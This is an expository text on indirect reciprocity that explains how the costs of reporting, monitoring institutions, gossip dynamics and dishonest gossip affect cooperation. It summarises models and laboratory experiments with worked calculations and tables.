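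A strict norm may fail to sustain cooperation even when people compromise on their opinions. In *Making public reputation out of private assessments*, Mun, Le and Baek (2024) studied reputations that can take any value between 0 (bad) and 1 (good), and let people repeatedly average their opinions. Only L1, L3, L4 and L7, the four norms under which people approve when a good person helps a bad one, kept full cooperation stable against errors. Under stern judging, averaging only made people settle sooner on a reputation of one half for everybody.

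## The cost of observing others and who pays it

The condition q > c/b treats q, the chance of knowing someone's reputation, as given, but in practice people have to work to make reputations known. If Alice refuses to help Bob, somebody has to watch her and report what she did. Somebody also has to judge the refusal, which may mean finding out whether Bob deserved help. A donor who meets Alice later then has to find out her reputation by asking around or looking her up.

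Producing information is the hardest of these costs to cover, because a report mostly benefits people other than the one who makes it. Consulting information benefits the donor who does it, so donors will consult whenever the answer is worth more to them than the cost of getting it. Under private assessment, each observer bears the cost of judging separately, but a single system can judge once for everyone.

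### Why reporting dies out

Suzuki and Kimura (2013), in *Indirect reciprocity is sensitive to costs of information transfer*, argued that any cost of reporting, however small, destroys indirect reciprocity. Their argument has three premises:

1. Making a report costs the reporter something.
2. Everyone can use the report, including people who never make any.
3. Reporting doesn't change the reporter's own reputation, which depends only on how the reporter acts as a donor.

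Let c_R be the cost of a report and s the share of observed acts that a player reports. If each player observes one act per round, the average payoff per round is

payoff = b × (chance of receiving help) − c × (chance of giving help) − c_R × s.

How much help a player receives depends on their reputation, which other people's reports determine. How much help they give depends on their action rule and the reputations of the people they meet. In a very large population, a player's own reports have no noticeable effect on the help they receive or give, so s appears only in the last term. So of two players with the same action rule, the one who reports less always earns more.

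In a population of discriminators who follow simple standing or stern judging, with b = 5, c = 1 and 5% of intended help failing, a discriminator who never reports earns 3.62 per round. One who reports everything, at a cost of 0.05 per report, earns 3.57. Reporting benefits the population far more than it costs, since 0.05 per person protects an income of 3.62, but any individual earns more by leaving it to others. Someone who does this is a second-order free rider, who benefits from monitoring without contributing to it.

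Suzuki and Kimura proved the result for every assessment rule based on the donor's reputation, the recipient's reputation and the donor's action. A larger benefit doesn't sustain reporting either, because reporters and non-reporters receive it equally. Once nobody reports, everyone keeps the good reputation they started with, so discriminators help defectors as readily as they help each other, and defectors take over.

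The same study also included a simulation of 200 players with image scores from −5 to +5. In each round, an observer watched a donor and either updated the donor's score for everyone, at a cost, or did nothing. When reporting was free, cooperation evolved under image scoring, simple standing and stern judging if the cost of helping was low enough and players had enough interactions. When a report cost 1% of the benefit of being helped, cooperation did not evolve under any of these norms. The result was the same when recipients made the reports. The simulation used tournament selection, in which two players are compared and the one with the higher payoff reproduces, so even a tiny cost could decide which of two otherwise equal players reproduced.

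Suzuki and Kimura removed the third premise by giving observers a reputation for reporting. They added a "second-order observer", who watched the observer and could raise the observer's score for making a report or lower it for not making one. But second-order observation was also costly, and skipping it carried no penalty, so those who did it earned less than those who didn't and disappeared. Cooperation again failed to evolve. Cooperation survived only when second-order observation was free. Adding third-order observers would move the same problem up one level.

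The other premises can also fail. People may pass on reports in conversations they would have had anyway, so gossip can take little extra effort. Or they may watch others for their own use and tell nobody, which leaves nothing for a free rider to use but can let people's opinions diverge. Suzuki and Kimura suggest, but did not test, that reporting might also survive if reporters were concentrated in the same groups or in the same part of a social network, because they would share the benefits mainly with each other.

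### Making everyone pay first

*Indirect reciprocity can overcome free-rider problems on costly moral assessment* (Sasaki, Okada and Nakai, 2016) shows how to remove the third premise without adding another level of observers. In the model, a single system judges all donors and charges a fee, k, before each round. Anyone who doesn't pay gets a "nasty" label. Discriminators help only recipients who have paid and have a good reputation.

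The population can contain unconditional cooperators, defectors, discriminators who pay the fee and discriminators who evade it. Without the label, evaders always earn k more than payers, as Suzuki and Kimura's argument implies. The label changes this comparison. Suppose nearly everyone is a paying discriminator and follows either simple standing or stern judging.

1. The share of payers with a good reputation is 1/(1 + e), as before, where e is the chance that intended help fails.
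2. A payer therefore receives (1 − e)b/(1 + e) on average, gives help at a cost of (1 − e)c/(1 + e), and pays k.
3. Someone who doesn't pay receives no help from anybody. The best such a person can do is to refuse everyone and earn zero.
4. Paying is stable if (1 − e)(b − c)/(1 + e) is greater than k.

For b = 1.5, c = 1 and e = 0.01, the left side is 0.49. A fee of 0.3 leaves payers with 0.19 per round, so paying is stable. With the usual values of b = 5, c = 1 and e = 0.05, the fee could be as high as 3.62.

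Sasaki and colleagues calculated that with a fee of 0.3 in the first example, about 61.5% of all possible starting mixtures of the four strategies lead to a population of paying discriminators, a share called the basin of attraction. The arrangement is therefore not easy to start when helping brings only a small gain. Under the same equations, in a population of only payers and defectors, about 61% must be payers before paying can spread. With b = 5, c = 1 and e = 0.05, the threshold for the same fee is only about 8%.

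These figures are probably too favorable, because the system in the model judges everyone equally well however few people pay, whereas a real system could hardly operate on one person's fee. In the first example, a lone payer among evading discriminators would earn about 1.19 per round, because all the evaders would use the system to identify the payer as the only person entitled to help. The evaders would earn nothing.

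Discriminators also have to refuse to help evaders. Some players might pay the fee themselves but help anyone with a good reputation, whether or not that person has paid. When everybody pays, these tolerant players earn as much as the others, so they can become common by chance and make evasion profitable. Sasaki and colleagues report preliminary results suggesting that occasional errors in payment or in the labels give stricter players an advantage.

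### Who detects non-payment?

The main model assumes that the system has an exact record of who has paid and that obtaining it costs nothing. This is more plausible for payments than for reports, because a central account can list the payments it receives, but nobody has a list of the acts that observers saw and chose not to report.

Paying can also remain stable when the list contains errors. If the system mislabels payers and evaders equally often, the formulas in Sasaki and colleagues' supplement allow an error rate of up to about 22% in the example with b = 1.5 and k = 0.3. But nobody in the model spends anything to keep the error rate that low.

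*Institutions of public judgment established by social contract and taxation* (Kessinger and Plotkin, 2024) studies an institution that has to look for tax evaders. Its members judge donors, announce the reputations to everyone and live on the tax. The paper assumes that without the institution people would judge privately by stern judging and everyone would end up defecting, so the institution is worth the entire gain from cooperation. With b = 5, c = 1 and a single member who misjudges 2% of acts, that gain is 0.98 × 4 = 3.92 per person per round, which is the highest tax people would rationally accept. They would accept less if they already cooperated within smaller groups that shared information.

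An individual still has a reason to evade the tax, because the institution can carry on without one person's payment. Kessinger and Plotkin therefore let the institution audit people at random. In each round, an audit catches an evader with probability δ, and the evader then gets a bad reputation. If the tax is a fraction r of the highest acceptable tax, discriminators who evade it cannot invade when δ is greater than r. For example, if the tax is 0.39, a tenth of the maximum, they cannot invade when audits catch more than one evader in ten each round.

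Defectors who evade the tax are easier to deal with, since most of them already have bad reputations. In the same example, without audits, they could invade only if the tax took about 95% of the maximum. So audits are needed mainly for people who help others but don't pay for the system.

The institution's members may also sell good reputations. If a member who takes a bribe is caught with probability β and loses one round's salary, the smallest bribe worth taking is β times that salary. Suppose the institution has one member, who serves 1,000 people and collects the tax of 0.39 from each. A defector who always bribes earns b minus the bribe, where b = 5, while an honest taxpayer earns 3.53. To keep such defectors out, the bribe must exceed 1.47, so β must be at least about 0.4%. A lower tax makes the institution easier to corrupt because its member has less salary to lose. If the tax were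 a hundredth of the maximum, the salary would be a tenth as large and β would have to be about 2.9%.

In this model, nobody pays to audit the institution's members. The second-order problem therefore remains, but it is much smaller than the one Suzuki and Kimura described, because the population has to watch one official instead of a thousand players. Kessinger and Plotkin also leave open how people would establish such an institution. *Adherence to public institutions that foster cooperation*, an earlier study of the tax people would pay for public monitoring, left the same question open. Monitoring institutions can also raise money by charging donors for each reputation they look up, as competing monitors do in *Voting by Hands Promotes Institutionalised Monitoring in Indirect Reciprocity* (Nakamura and Dieckmann, 2016).

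### What a reputation is worth to a donor

If checking reputations is costly, donors may have surprisingly little incentive to do it. Suppose that nearly everyone is a discriminator, that all reputations are public and correct, and that a donor can avoid the cost of checking by helping everyone. Refusing everyone would also avoid this cost, but the donor would lose almost all the help they receive. We can calculate the highest cost at which checking is still worthwhile.

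1. The share of good recipients, g, is 1/(1 + e), so a share 1 − g are bad.
2. A donor who looks refuses the bad recipients. A donor who doesn't look tries to help them and succeeds with probability 1 − e.
3. Under simple standing, helping a bad recipient doesn't harm the donor's reputation. The only loss is c, so looking is worth (1 − e)(1 − g)c per decision.
4. Under stern judging, helping a bad recipient also gives the donor a bad reputation and costs them the next benefit, which would have arrived with probability 1 − e. Looking is therefore worth (1 − e)(1 − g)[c + (1 − e)b].

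For b = 5, c = 1 and e = 0.05, these values are about 0.045 and 0.26. They equal the discriminators' lead over unconditional cooperators in the earlier comparison of the two norms, because an unconditional cooperator acts like a donor who doesn't look. The table shows how the values vary with the rate at which intended help fails.

| Intended help that fails | Recipients with a bad reputation | Value of looking, simple standing | Value of looking, stern judging |
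|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.0% | 0.010 | 0.058 |
| 5% | 4.8% | 0.045 | 0.26 |
| 10% | 9.1% | 0.082 | 0.45 |
| 20% | 16.7% | 0.13 | 0.67 |

Donors have less reason to check reputations when people behave better. If everyone always helped, every recipient would have a good reputation and checking would have no benefit. But defectors remain rare only because donors check. A donor who checks and refuses to help a defector saves the cost of helping, c, and also helps protect everyone else from defectors, but gets no reward for protecting them. Donors can therefore free ride on other donors' checking too, even though those who check get part of the benefit.

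Looking becomes more valuable when defectors are present. If they make up 10% of the population and discriminators the rest, about 13% of recipients are bad, and looking is worth 0.12 under simple standing and 0.63 under stern judging. Under simple standing, looking at a cost of 0.1 would be worthwhile only if defectors made up more than about 7% of the population. Below that level, donors who help blindly earn more than those who look, and as blind helpers become common, defectors can return. Looking is worthwhile at a higher cost under stern judging because donors who don't look are punished.

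Donors can also spend less on observation by checking only when they have reason to be suspicious. Suppose they can see for free whether a recipient helped or refused last time, but must pay to learn whether a refusal was justified. Under simple standing, anyone who helped is good, so only refusals need checking. With e = 0.05, about 4.8% of acts are justified refusals and another 4.8% are failures to help someone good, so a donor has to check fewer than one recipient in ten. Each check has an even chance of saving the donor (1 − e)c, so it is worth up to 0.475c, more than ten times as much as checking a recipient at random.

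### The effort of judging

The same reasoning applies to observers who judge donors. Under image scoring, they never need the recipient's reputation. Under simple standing, they need it only when the donor refuses to help, which happens in about 9.5% of acts in the example. Under stern judging, they need it every time. So the norm that gives donors the strongest reason to look up reputations also requires observers to look them up most often.

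Who does the observing depends on how people share opinions. If everyone in a group of 100 watches every act and forms a private opinion, 98 third parties judge each donor separately. A central system needs to make only one judgment per act, which is one reason everyone could be better off paying a fee or tax than watching for themselves.

### What people pay for in experiments

Laboratory participants cut back on reporting when it costs money, though they rarely stop altogether. Hoffmann, Kittel and Larsen (2020), in *Information exchange in laboratory markets*, formed 20 groups of nine people in Vienna, each with three investors and six recipients. In every round, each investor met one recipient and could send up to ten tokens, which the experimenters tripled. The recipient then decided how much to return. In half of the groups, investors could tell the other investors what had happened,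 at a cost that varied at random between zero and one token (ten euro cents).

Investors usually shared information when it was free, but did so after only 8.9% of interactions when it cost one token. Free sharing increased the amount recipients returned by about 2.6 tokens for every ten that investors sent, compared with groups that couldn't share.

Even when sharing information is free, it can put someone at a disadvantage by helping a rival. In some groups, Hoffmann and colleagues gave bonuses of 10 and 5 euros to the two highest-earning investors after every eighth round. The bonuses made investors about 20 percentage points less likely to share information, and the amounts that recipients returned fell almost to the level without sharing.

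Investors also rewarded each other for sharing. They were about 34 percentage points more likely to share information if the other investors had always shared than if the others never had, and they tended to exclude those who kept information to themselves. This is direct reciprocity among three people who can recognise each other and choose whom to tell. Suzuki and Kimura's second premise doesn't hold in such a group, because investors can deny information to free riders. It is harder to see how this would work in a large, anonymous population.

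How long a report remains available also matters. In *Endogenous monitoring through voluntary reporting in an infinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma game*, Kamei and Nesterov (2024) had participants play in groups of eight, with a new random partner each round and a 95% chance of another round. After each round, players could report truthfully whether their partner had cooperated. Reporting was either free or cost one point, a fifteenth of what each player gained when both cooperated instead of both defecting. The report went either to the partner's next partner only or into a record that all later partners could see.

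| Who sees the report | Free reporting | Reporting costs one point |
|---|---|---|
| The next partner only | Most players report, and groups cooperate well | Few players report, with almost no effect on cooperation |
| All later partners | Groups cooperate well | Players report only occasionally, but reports accumulate and cooperation develops |

A lasting record makes each report useful to more people, and players more often paid to report when there was one. A group also needs fewer reports, because later partners can still use the old ones. Members still have an incentive to leave reporting to others, but the group can cooperate even if many of them do. Kamei and Nesterov contrast their result with a 2018 experiment by Camera and Casari, in which players could pay to make someone's conduct visible for up to six rounds. That option did not improve cooperation. It also cost more than reporting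 did in Kamei and Nesterov's experiment, at about a sixth of the gain from cooperating.

Some people report without expecting anything in return. *Reputation Transmission without Benefit to the Reporter* (Kamei and Putterman, 2018) describes an experiment in which many cooperators paid to report a partner who had defected, although they could not gain any money by it. The report could reduce the defector's later earnings and help the next partner. Hoffmann and colleagues saw a similar motive in investors, who were about 15 percentage points more likely to share information after a recipient had returned less than they sent. Such motives can keep a reporting system going among people who already have them, but they don't answer Suzuki and Kimura's evolutionary question of how a willingness to pay for reports could survive if it always lowers a person's payoff.

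Kamei and Nesterov cite a 2013 experiment by Duffy and colleagues as evidence that groups can cooperate well when people buy information about their partners' past. *Reputation-based cooperation* (Swakman, Molleman and colleagues, 2016) looks more closely at what information people choose to buy. Participants played 100 rounds in groups of ten. Helping cost the donor 200 points and gave the recipient 250. Donors could see a recipient's last three decisions for free, and in some groups they could pay 5 points to learn what the recipient had known when making one of those decisions.

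Donors bought second-order information mainly to check refusals, which accounted for 87.5% of paid requests, compared with 62.5% of requests when the information was free. They asked most often about recipients with mixed records. Both habits make sense if information is worth buying only when it might change a decision. Donors helped 60% of the time when the information was free, 51% when they had to pay for it and 48% when it was unavailable, but with only four to six groups in each condition, these differences were not statistically significant.

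People ignore some information even when they need only click to see it. *Experimental evidence of selective inattention in reputation-based cooperation* (Okada, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2018) reports how much information students looked up in the online helping game described earlier. They could open up to four of the ten items available about each recipient, but opened none in 14% of decisions. In another 25%, they checked whether the recipient had helped but not whom the recipient had been dealing with.

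## How gossip brings opinions together

Stern judging fails under private assessment because people who only watch and judge for themselves don't agree enough. Talking to each other is an obvious remedy. *Gossip promotes cooperation only when it is pro-socially motivated* defines gossip as a sender telling a receiver about a target who is absent or doesn't know what the sender is saying. Learning about people through gossip also takes less effort and carries less risk than dealing with them first-hand.

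In mathematical models, gossip usually means copying another person's opinion. For example, Charlie drops his own opinion of Bob and adopts Alice's. Charlie and Alice now agree, but Charlie has discarded his own observation of Bob without adding a new one. If he had watched Bob instead, the group would have gained an observation.

Suppose 60 people in a group of 100 think Bob is good. If they copy each other at random, the number who think so goes up or down by chance but stays at 60 on average. If they keep copying until everyone agrees, they have a 60% chance of settling on "good" and a 40% chance of settling on "bad".

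### A model of copying

Kawakatsu, Kessinger and Plotkin (2023), in *A mechanistic model of gossip, reputations, and cooperation*, studied how much copying a population needs. Their model repeats three steps:

1. Everyone forms a private opinion of everyone else. For each donor, an observer looks at one randomly chosen act and judges it by the norm, using the observer's own opinion of the recipient. Two observers rarely look at the same act, so their new opinions of the donor are independent.
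2. People gossip for T rounds. In each round, everyone picks a random member of the group and adopts that member's opinion of Bob. They do the same, with new random picks, for every other person.
3. People play the donation game, using the opinions they now hold.

The gossip duration, τ, is the number of rounds, T, divided by the number of people, N. In a group of 100, a duration of 1 means 100 rounds, in which people copy an opinion of Bob 10,000 times.

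To see how this affects opinion agreement, h_G, we can trace opinions back to their sources.

1. Alice got her present opinion of Bob from someone in the last round, who got it from someone in the round before, and so on back to one original observer. The same is true of Charlie.
2. At each step back, there is a chance of 1/N that the two chains lead to the same person. The chance that they never meet in T rounds is (1 − 1/N)^T, which is close to exp(−τ) in a large group.
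3. If the chains meet, both opinions come from the same observation, so Alice and Charlie agree. If the chains never meet, the opinions are still independent, and Charlie thinks Bob bad with probability 1 − h whatever Alice thinks.

Therefore

1 − h_G = (1 − h) × exp(−τ).

Without gossip, h_G equals h, and the independence theorem rules out stable discrimination. As τ grows, h_G approaches 1, its value under public assessment. Group size also matters, because in an infinitely large population the chains would never meet, so no number of rounds would bring people's opinions together.

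### Asking one person

In a second version of the model, one randomly chosen person serves as the source of all gossip in each period. For each person in the group, everyone else either adopts the source's opinion, with probability Q, or keeps their own. Alice and Charlie both consult the source about Bob with probability Q², and then they agree. Otherwise their opinions are independent. The result is the same as for gossip among peers if 1 − Q² = exp(−τ), or

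τ = −ln(1 − Q²).

A duration of 1 is equivalent to an 80% chance of consulting the source. Kawakatsu and colleagues point out that Q² also plays the same role as E in the earlier model of empathy, where E is the chance that an observer judges a donor by the donor's own opinion of the recipient. To judge Alice this way, Charlie has to know what she thinks of Bob, and he knows this without asking her if both have consulted the same source.

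The two kinds of gossip produce the same agreement but require very different amounts of talk. In a group of 100, a duration of 0.11 means 11 rounds, so each person copies about 1,100 opinions before the next observation. Consulting a single source one time in three has the same effect, but each person copies only about 33 opinions. In a group of 1,000, gossip between peers would take about 110 rounds, while consulting the single source one time in three would still be enough. Durations that look short can involve a great deal of gossip, and the model deducts nothing from people's payoffs for it.

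### How much gossip stern judging needs

We can find the critical duration for stern judging from the formulas for h and h_G. We assume b = 5, c = 1, an assessment error rate of 2% and no implementation errors.

1. Alice thinks Bob is good and is deciding whether to help him. If the observer agrees with her, helping raises her chance of a good reputation by 0.96. If the observer disagrees, helping lowers it by 0.96. Helping pays if 0.96 × (2h_G − 1) × 5 is greater than 1, so h_G must be above 0.604.
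2. Apart from errors, an observer thinks a discriminator bad whenever the two disagree about the recipient, which has a chance of 2h(1 − h_G). Therefore h = 0.98 − 0.96 × 2h(1 − h_G). When h_G is 0.604, h is 0.557.
3. The relation between h and h_G then gives exp(−τ) = 0.396/0.443 = 0.893, so τ is about 0.11.

If b is only twice c, h_G must be above 0.76, and the critical duration rises to about 0.32. Allowing 2% of intended help to fail raises the two durations slightly, to 0.12 and 0.34. Some gossip is necessary however large the benefit, but no amount of it is enough if b/c is below about 1.04, the threshold for public assessment at this error rate.

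Kawakatsu and colleagues derived the threshold by testing discriminators against unconditional cooperators and defectors. Murase and Hilbe found the same threshold in *Indirect reciprocity under opinion synchronization* and showed that meeting it also protects discriminators against every other action rule, including helping at random.

The table shows what happens in a population of discriminators who follow stern judging, with 2% assessment errors.

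| Gossip duration, τ | Rounds in a group of 100 | Equivalent chance of consulting a single source | Share of good opinions, h | Opinion agreement, h_G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% | 50% | 0.50 |
| 0.11 | 11 | 32% | 56% | 0.60 |
| 0.32 | 32 | 52% | 67% | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 63% | 78% | 0.87 |
| 1 | 100 | 80% | 94% | 0.98 |

Copying doesn't change the average opinion of each person while it is going on, but it makes donors and observers agree about more recipients. In the next round of observation, observers therefore condemn fewer of the donors' acts, which raises the share of good opinions from 50% to 94%.

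At the threshold for b = 5, only about 56% of opinions are good. The norm is stable, but donors refuse to help almost half the time, and a discriminator earns about 2.2 per round out of a possible 3.9. A larger benefit lowers the threshold because people will then tolerate observers who often condemn them, but it doesn't make those observers agree. For donors to help 90% of the time, the duration would have to be about 0.77, or seven times the threshold.

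A population of defectors also remains stable. In simulations of 100 players with a gossip duration of 0.4, b/c = 5 and both error rates at 2%, Kawakatsu and colleagues found that populations starting with enough discriminators ended up with only discriminators, and the others ended up with only defectors.

Under simple standing, more gossip is needed to keep out unconditional cooperators as the benefit rises, because they do better when help is worth more. By the same formulas, the critical duration is about 0.61 when b is twice c and 1.54 when b is five times c. But cooperation under simple standing doesn't depend on keeping unconditional cooperators out, since they can form a stable mixture with discriminators. With b = 5 and c = 1, simple standing needs no gossip to keep out defectors.

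### Mistakes and bias in what people pass on

In the model so far, everyone copies opinions perfectly. Kawakatsu and colleagues also let people mishear, so that someone who consults a peer with a good opinion of Bob sometimes forms a bad one, or the reverse. If both mistakes are equally likely, stern judging needs a longer period of gossip, and it needs a higher benefit-to-cost ratio even if people gossip forever.

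More rounds of gossip also mean more chances to mishear. Suppose people in a group of 100 make a mistake 1% of the time when they copy an opinion. After 11 rounds, the gap between the share of people who think well of a helper and the share who think well of a defector shrinks to 80% of its original size. After 100 rounds, it shrinks to 13%, and two people agree about someone only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Their opinions then have little to do with what anyone did until people observe each other again.

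Mistakes can also go mostly in one direction. Kawakatsu and colleagues varied this bias while holding the total amount of noise fixed. They tested three noise levels, which in a group of 100 correspond to error rates of 0.25%, 1% and 1.75% per copy when both mistakes are equally likely. Under stern judging, a bias towards good reports always reduced the amount of gossip needed. A bias towards bad reports increased it at the lowest noise level. At the two higher levels, a slight bias towards bad reports increased it but a strong one reduced it, and with a strong bias in either direction people could need less gossip than if they had made no mistakes.

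A strong negative bias helps because people agree sooner when nearly all their mistakes go the same way. Under stern judging, donors earn a good reputation equally by helping someone everyone thinks is good or by refusing someone everyone thinks is bad, so either kind of agreement makes the right choice clear. Under simple standing and shunning, a negative bias only made it harder to keep defectors out.

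This is weak support for malicious gossip. Everyone in the model had the same bias and applied it to everybody, whereas a real gossip might speak badly of rivals and praise friends. The model also leaves out people who lie for their own advantage.

### Agreeing on a false opinion

Under stern judging, agreement on a false opinion usually harms the group less than disagreement does. With a 2% rate of assessment errors, donors help only half the time if mistaken opinions stay private, but 98% of the time if everyone adopts them.

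Shared opinions compare less favourably for the person being judged. If observers err independently, 2% of them think Alice bad and she loses about 2% of the help she would have received. If they share their errors, she usually loses nothing, but one time in fifty everybody refuses her. Her average loss is the same, but she bears a new risk. In *Gossip Agents*, Wu and Silva (2026) found a related effect among simulated learning agents. When the agents shared opinions with everyone, their total income rose but was distributed less equally.

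False agreement does more damage when people have few chances to correct it. In the model, everyone observes Alice again before each period of gossip, so a false consensus about her doesn't last. If they stopped watching and only copied, it would last forever, because nobody would have a different opinion to copy. A group that disagrees about Alice at least contains some people who are right. Gossip also helps less under a norm that already tolerates disagreement. Under simple standing, with independent opinions and 2% errors, 87.5% of opinions are good, so full agreement can raise that share by only about ten percentage points.

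### Copying and averaging

People could also combine their opinions. *Opinion Exchange Dynamics* (Mossel and Tamuz, 2014) describes two standard models of how opinions spread. In the voter model, each person repeatedly adopts the opinion of a randomly chosen neighbour, as in Kawakatsu and colleagues' model of gossip. In the DeGroot model, introduced in 1974, opinions are numbers, and each person repeatedly takes a weighted average of their own opinion and their neighbours'. If everyone is connected, directly or through others, their opinions converge on a weighted average of the original ones.

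Averaging opinions uses everyone's evidence. Suppose 101 people each watch a different act of Bob's, and each has a 60% chance of forming the right opinion of him. If they copy each other until they agree, they are right 60% of the time, no more often than a single observer. If they average their opinions with equal weight and choose whichever label, good or bad, is nearer the average, they are right about 98% of the time.

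Mossel and Tamuz show that equal weights are best. If 100 of these people talk only to one person in the middle, and everyone gives equal weight to each person they listen to, including themselves, the person in the middle ends up with about a third of the total weight. The group is then right almost exactly when that person is, which is 60% of the time. The original opinions must also be right on average, because averaging preserves a mistake that everyone shares. *(Failure of the) Wisdom of the crowds* (2013) attributes this condition to work by Golub and Jackson.

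Better evidence doesn't guarantee more cooperation. Stern judging still failed when Mun and colleagues let people average their opinions. If everybody has a reputation of 0.9 and therefore gives 90% of full help, their reputations under stern judging fall to 0.82, then 0.70, and eventually 0.5. Copying avoids this decline because each opinion remains either good or bad. Under simple standing, a reputation of 0.9 rises to 0.91 and eventually returns to 1.

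Averaging can also protect people who judge by a different rule. Someone in a simple-standing population who judged others slightly too harshly would earn less than everyone else if opinions weren't averaged. When they are, that person's harsh opinions hardly affect the average that everyone acts on, so people like them earn the same as others and can become more common by chance.

Both kinds of gossip bring a whole population into agreement only if opinions can reach everyone. Kawakatsu and colleagues let anyone consult anyone, and they leave open whether a population divided into groups would form camps with opposite views of the same person. *Realistic gossip in Trust Game on networks* (2025) simulated gossip that spreads through local contacts, in a game where one player entrusts resources to another. Gossip increased total resources but tended to favour defectors, because cooperators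 couldn't identify them.

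## Whether gossip can be trusted

Gossip can bring opinions together only if people bother to talk and mostly tell the truth. In the copying models, false reports come from mishearing, and nobody has a reason to keep quiet or to lie. Real people can have reasons to do both. The psychologist Michele Gelfand points out in Stanford Report (2024) that gossiping takes time and energy and gives away information that may be valuable. Someone who does speak may gain more by lying than by telling the truth. Hess and Hagen (2006) write in *Psychological adaptations for assessing gossip veracity* that signals evolve because they benefit the sender, not the recipient.

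Suppose that a donor gives up c = 1 to give a recipient b = 5, and that discriminators believe what they hear. Alice may lie to hide her own refusals to help. A defector earns 5s per round if a share s of donors think she is good, while a discriminator earns 4, so refusing and lying about it earns more than helping if more than 80% of donors believe the lie. Alice may also praise an ally who never helps anyone, and each donor she misleads then gives up 1 to give the ally 5. Or she may call a rival bad. The rival then loses 5 for each donor who believes her, which may put Alice ahead in a competition for partners or status.

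### What listeners do with gossip

Sommerfeld, Krambeck and colleagues (2007), in *Gossip as an alternative for direct observation in games of indirect reciprocity*, had 14 groups of nine students play a helping game. Students saw either two or all six of another player's earlier decisions and wrote a short comment, which another student read before deciding whether to help that player. Players who had helped more often got more positive comments, and readers acted on them. But students who read gossip helped cooperators less often, and defectors more often, than students who saw the decisions themselves.

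Some students saw both the record and a comment about it. The comment influenced them even though it added no facts. According to a newspaper report on the experiment, *Facts prove no match for gossip* (2007), praise could win help for players who had been consistently mean, and malicious comments could deprive generous players of help.

A year later, in *Multiple gossip statements and their effect on reputation and trustworthiness*, the same group (Sommerfeld, Krambeck and Milinski, 2008) tested whether several comments work better than one. They recruited 132 students in Kiel and Vienna. Giving cost the donor 1.25 euros and earned the recipient 2 euros. This time every comment writer saw all six decisions. Each donor then met the same recipient three times without knowing it, once with the full record, once with one comment and once with comments from three different writers. The table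 gives the share of donors who helped, estimated from the lines the researchers fitted to their data.

| What donors saw | Recipient had helped once in six rounds | Recipient had helped six times | Variation explained by recipient's record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full record | 37% | 80% | 46% |
| One comment | 26% | 75% | 61% |
| Three comments | 16% | 84% | 98% |

Donors discriminated most sharply when they read three comments. The researchers suggest that a comment already contains someone's judgment, and that people like to conform to their group. The percentages in the last column describe only six group averages, so they are a poor guide to how predictable any single donor was.

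In other rounds, the researchers supplied the comments themselves. Donors mostly followed the majority, with 32% helping after two negative comments and one positive, and 71% after two positive and one negative. A lone liar would therefore have had limited influence. But Sommerfeld and colleagues acknowledge that nobody in their experiment could gain by lying, and Giardini, Balliet and colleagues (2021) make the same criticism of most gossip experiments in *Four Puzzles of Reputation-Based Cooperation*.

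People seem to be just as trusting in ordinary life. *Gossip and reputation in everyday life* followed 309 people in the Netherlands for ten days and collected 5,284 instances of gossip. Receivers overwhelmingly believed what they heard and changed their opinions accordingly. When their opinion of someone improved, they were also more willing to help that person.

### When nothing rewards honesty

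*Deception Undermines the Stability of Cooperation in Games of Indirect Reciprocity* (Számadó, Szalai and Scheuring, 2016) simulates how honesty evolves. 100 players repeatedly asked one another about third parties and adopted the answers. Each player had one rule for how to treat recipients and another for what to report. A player could report honestly, call everybody good, call everybody bad, or always say the opposite of what they believed. At least 80% of the players were honest at the start.

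The researchers ran 1,700 simulations for each norm, with b between one and five times c. Cooperation lasted 10,000 generations in 96 runs under simple standing, 89 under shunning, two under image scoring and none under stern judging. Even these figures overstate how well the norms sustained cooperation, because a run counted as a survival if cooperation exceeded just 5%. Starting with 90% honest players made little difference.

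No player in this model gains from lying. Reporting doesn't lower the reporter's payoff or affect how others treat them, so honest and dishonest players with the same rule for helping earn the same. Selection therefore doesn't favor honesty, which rises and falls by chance, and by the end of the simulations the mix of reporting rules looked random. Suzuki and Kimura had found that reporting dies out if it lowers the reporter's payoff at all. Here it doesn't, and players keep reporting.

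Like mishearing, lying does the most damage when opinions pass through many people. If 5% of people always report the opposite of what they believe, each retelling shrinks the difference between what people hear about helpers and about defectors by 10%. After the 11 rounds of copying that stern judging needed in a group of 100, 31% of the difference would remain, and a listener would be right about 66% of the time even if the first observer had made no mistake. If 20% were liars, less than 1% of the difference would remain. Consulting a single source involves only one retelling, but when that source is a liar, everyone who asks gets the same false answer.

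Számadó and colleagues say reports could stay honest if speakers and listeners have common interests, if lying is costly, or if listeners can check what they hear. They argue that the standard theory of indirect reciprocity rules out all three conditions, because it assumes free communication in a large population where the same people almost never meet again. Real groups are usually smaller and less anonymous.

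### Honesty between people with shared interests

In *Honesty and dishonesty in gossip strategies*, Wu, Számadó and colleagues (2021) worked out when a gossip should tell the truth. In their model, Alice tells Charlie about Bob, and Charlie then decides how to treat him. Alice takes no part in their game, but she has a stake in each player, which measures how much she gains when that player gains. Her stake is positive for a friend and negative for a rival. The model assumes that Alice knows the truth about Bob and that Charlie believes her.

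In a single donation game, the reasoning is short.

1. If Charlie helps Bob, Bob gains b and Charlie loses c. Alice's payoff changes by (her stake in Bob × b) − (her stake in Charlie × c).
2. If this is positive, Alice wants Charlie to help, so she calls Bob good. If it is negative, she calls him bad.
3. Bob's past conduct doesn't appear in the formula.

So Charlie learns nothing about what Bob has done from Alice's best report. If she would tell the truth about Bob when he cooperates, she would lie about him when he defects, unless his conduct changed her stake in him. Even a loyal friend of Charlie's with no stake in Bob would always call Bob bad, so that Charlie wouldn't give up any payoff to help him. In a stag hunt, by contrast, Charlie does best by matching Bob's choice, so the same friend would always tell the truth.

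Reputation can give Charlie a similar reason to want the truth. We extend the calculation by assuming that everyone else has the right opinion of Bob and that Charlie loses one benefit if he gets a bad reputation. In the table, b = 5, c = 1 and Alice's stake in Charlie is positive.

| Alice's lie | Charlie's loss | Effect on Bob | Alice gains by lying if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls a good Bob bad | 4 | loses 5 | Bob is a rival, and her stake in him is more than 0.8 times as large as her stake in Charlie |
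| Calls a bad Bob good, under simple standing | 1 | gains 5 | her stake in Bob is more than 0.2 times her stake in Charlie |
| Calls a bad Bob good, under stern judging | 6 | gains 5 | her stake in Bob is more than 1.2 times her stake in Charlie |

Friends can therefore usually trust each other's gossip about strangers. Stern judging also discourages people from covering for their allies, since a listener who helps a bad person loses a good reputation as well as the cost of helping, c. But if the listener, Charlie, is a stranger in whom Alice has no stake, any interest in Bob's success or failure is enough to make her lie.

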